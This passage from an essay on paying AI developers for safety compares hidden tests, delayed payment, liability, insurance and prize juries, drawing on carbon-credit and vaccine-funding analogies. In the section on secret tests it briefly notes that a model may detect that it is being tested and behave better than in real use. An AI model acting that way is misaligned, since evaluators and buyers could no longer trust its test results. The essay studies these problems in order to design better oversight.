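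The evaluator has to keep finding neglected kinds of task and adding them to the test, because new questions of the same kinds don't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator writes new refusal questions every month, always about weapons or fraud. The developer never sees the same question twice, but it learns that self-harm never comes up. The evaluator can find such gaps by reading reports of real incidents, auditing which languages and skills the test covers, and checking whether different sets of tasks change the ranking of models. If it corrects a tenth of the test each round, the part of the limit that comes from the test's original bias falls to about 12% of its starting value after 20 rounds. Mistakes in finding the gaps would leave some further error.

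Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to a general-knowledge benchmark. Good performance required eight skills, of which the evaluator knew four. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections, it rose and then fell. The developers were simulated, so the results don't show how real companies would respond. Real evaluators may also be slow to make corrections. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public set of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

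Secrecy also makes a test harder to challenge. A developer that loses a discount can't check whether the questions were fair, and the public can't judge their quality. Independently paid verifiers could inspect the questions on behalf of both. But even when the questions are secret, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

### Paying later

A buyer can pay part of the price now and the rest once the model has proved safe in use. Suppose a customer holds back $300,000 for two years and pays it only if the model leaks no private data. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a leak from 20% to 10% is then worth $30,000 to the developer, whatever its effect on test scores. This works for harms that are fairly common and easy to notice. If the payment instead depended on avoiding a disaster, a safeguard that cut the chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 1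 in 2,000 would be worth only $150.

Sellers need money before their results are verified. For carbon projects, Delacote and colleagues suggest an upfront payment for basic costs, followed by more for verified results. They would also count credits as offsets only if an independent evaluation had confirmed the result. A company could still buy other credits as a contribution to the climate, but could not use them to meet its own emissions target. Similarly, an AI regulator could let a developer use a test score to get cheaper insurance, but not to justify weaker safeguards. A wrong score would then be less likely to lead to harm.

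Withholding payment gives the developer a reason to hide problems. Trout reports that cyber insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A developer waiting for its $300,000 might similarly avoid looking for leaks. Trout recommends laws that require companies to disclose such information.

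Buyers who sign repeated contracts may also learn less about sellers' costs than they hoped. White and Hanley point out that farmers have a reason to hide low costs if they expect the regulator to demand more next time. An AI developer might likewise keep quiet about a cheap safety improvement if announcing it would raise next year's pass mark. White and Hanley suggest that the regulator promise to change the original terms only in ways that leave no farmer worse off.

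If a buyer can't wait, it can discount uncertain results. Delacote and colleagues describe a method called Carbon at Risk, which might show that a project will keep at least 68% of its planned carbon stored in 95% of possible futures. A cautious buyer would then count 100 credits as 68. An insurer could base its price on the highest failure rate consistent with the test results. With no failures in 100 independent prompts, that rate is about 3% at 95% confidence, and with none in 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Developers would then gain from taking longer tests and would gain less from a lucky result on a short one.

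Discounts correct for random error but not for bias, and a flat discount can make adverse selection worse. Suppose two projects each sell 100 credits, and all of the first project's credits are real but only 10 of the second's are. If a buyer counts every credit at half its face value, each project gets paid for 50. The first project might then leave the market, while the second would still be paid for five times what it achieved.

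### Disasters too large to pay for

Liability law can make developers pay for the harm they cause, whatever their scores were, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society, but at most $50 million to the company. Withholding payments has a similar limit, because the developer can lose only the money the buyer has held back.

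Trout gives other reasons why liability is too weak on its own: AI companies are racing for a very large market, and young organisations tend to neglect rare disasters. Trout works for the AI insurance company AIUC, but did the research before joining.

Trout argues that insurance can help by making developers pay for risk in advance through premiums. The law would hold developers liable for catastrophes without proof of negligence. The developers would form a mutual insurer, a non-profit company owned by its customers, which could inspect its members, set safety standards and pay for research that benefits them all. The nuclear industry already has such an insurer for some of its risks. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one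 per 20,000 years.

This is encouraging evidence that insurers can estimate rare risks from few past losses, though AI systems change much faster than reactors. An insurer would still need some measure of each developer's safety, which brings back the problem of paying for scores. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely people use its models, would make rapid expansion more expensive. That could slow a reckless industry, but it wouldn't reward one company for being more careful than another of the same size.

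Insurers can also run out of money or withdraw. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the American government had to step in. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. An AI disaster that large would bankrupt a mutual insurer and all its members, and no insurance payment could compensate people who had died. For such risks, buyers and governments have to rely on precautions that developers must take before any loss occurs.

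### Judges instead of a formula

The Center for Global Development (CGD), a research institute, reports that in 2009 donors launched a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines, and that by 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The donors could specify in advance what the vaccines had to do, but nobody can yet write such a specification for most of AI alignment.

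A jury could instead decide afterwards who had done the most good, as one of the 2026 prize proposals suggested. It could reward useful work that nobody had thought to list, and refuse to reward a developer that had only prepared for a test. If the donors put the prize money in trust, they couldn't save money by declaring that nobody deserved it.

Good judgement takes a lot of expert time, though. If five experts each spend a day on each of 200 entries, they use 1,000 working days, or more than four years of one person's time. Delaying the prize also makes it worth less to contestants. At an interest rate of 10%, a $10 million prize paid in ten years is worth about $3.9 million today, and a researcher with a 1 in 20 chance of winning would value it at about $190,000.

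Experts may also disagree, as the English grassland specialists did even with an official classification to follow. A jury's opinion is still a proxy for safety, so researchers could learn what impresses the jurors. Choosing the jurors at random after the work was finished would make it harder to please particular people. Researchers would then try to impress the field as a whole, which would be a problem if the whole field had overlooked the same danger.

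A ten-year wait makes flattery less effective, but it doesn't help with a disaster that happens before the jury meets.

### Choosing a remedy

Most of these remedies can be combined. An insurer could offer a modest discount for a good score on a hidden test, require access to records of real use, and raise the premium if those records showed more harm than the test had predicted. The best combination depends on which distortion the buyer most expects.

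| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay per point | Effort moving away from unmeasured work | Less improvement of any kind |
| Several thresholds | Effort concentrated just below a pass mark | Rehearsal still pays |
| Payment for practices | Rehearsal for a test | Pays for work that would have happened anyway, or achieves little |
| Payment for practices and results | Neglect of work that nobody can observe | Needs a result that is hard to fake |
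| Hidden, random tests | Training only for known tasks | Each round reveals more of the test, and a model may recognise it |
| New kinds of task | Neglect of whatever the test omits | Someone has to find the gaps |
| Discounts for uncertainty | Lucky scores | Do not correct bias |
| Withheld payment and later checks | Good scores that don't lead to safe use | Hidden incidents, and too little incentive to prevent rare disasters |
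| Liability and insurance | Neglect of harm to outsiders | Losses larger than anyone can pay |
| Juries and retrospective prizes | Neglect of useful work that no formula describes | Cost, delay and contestants who try to please the judges |
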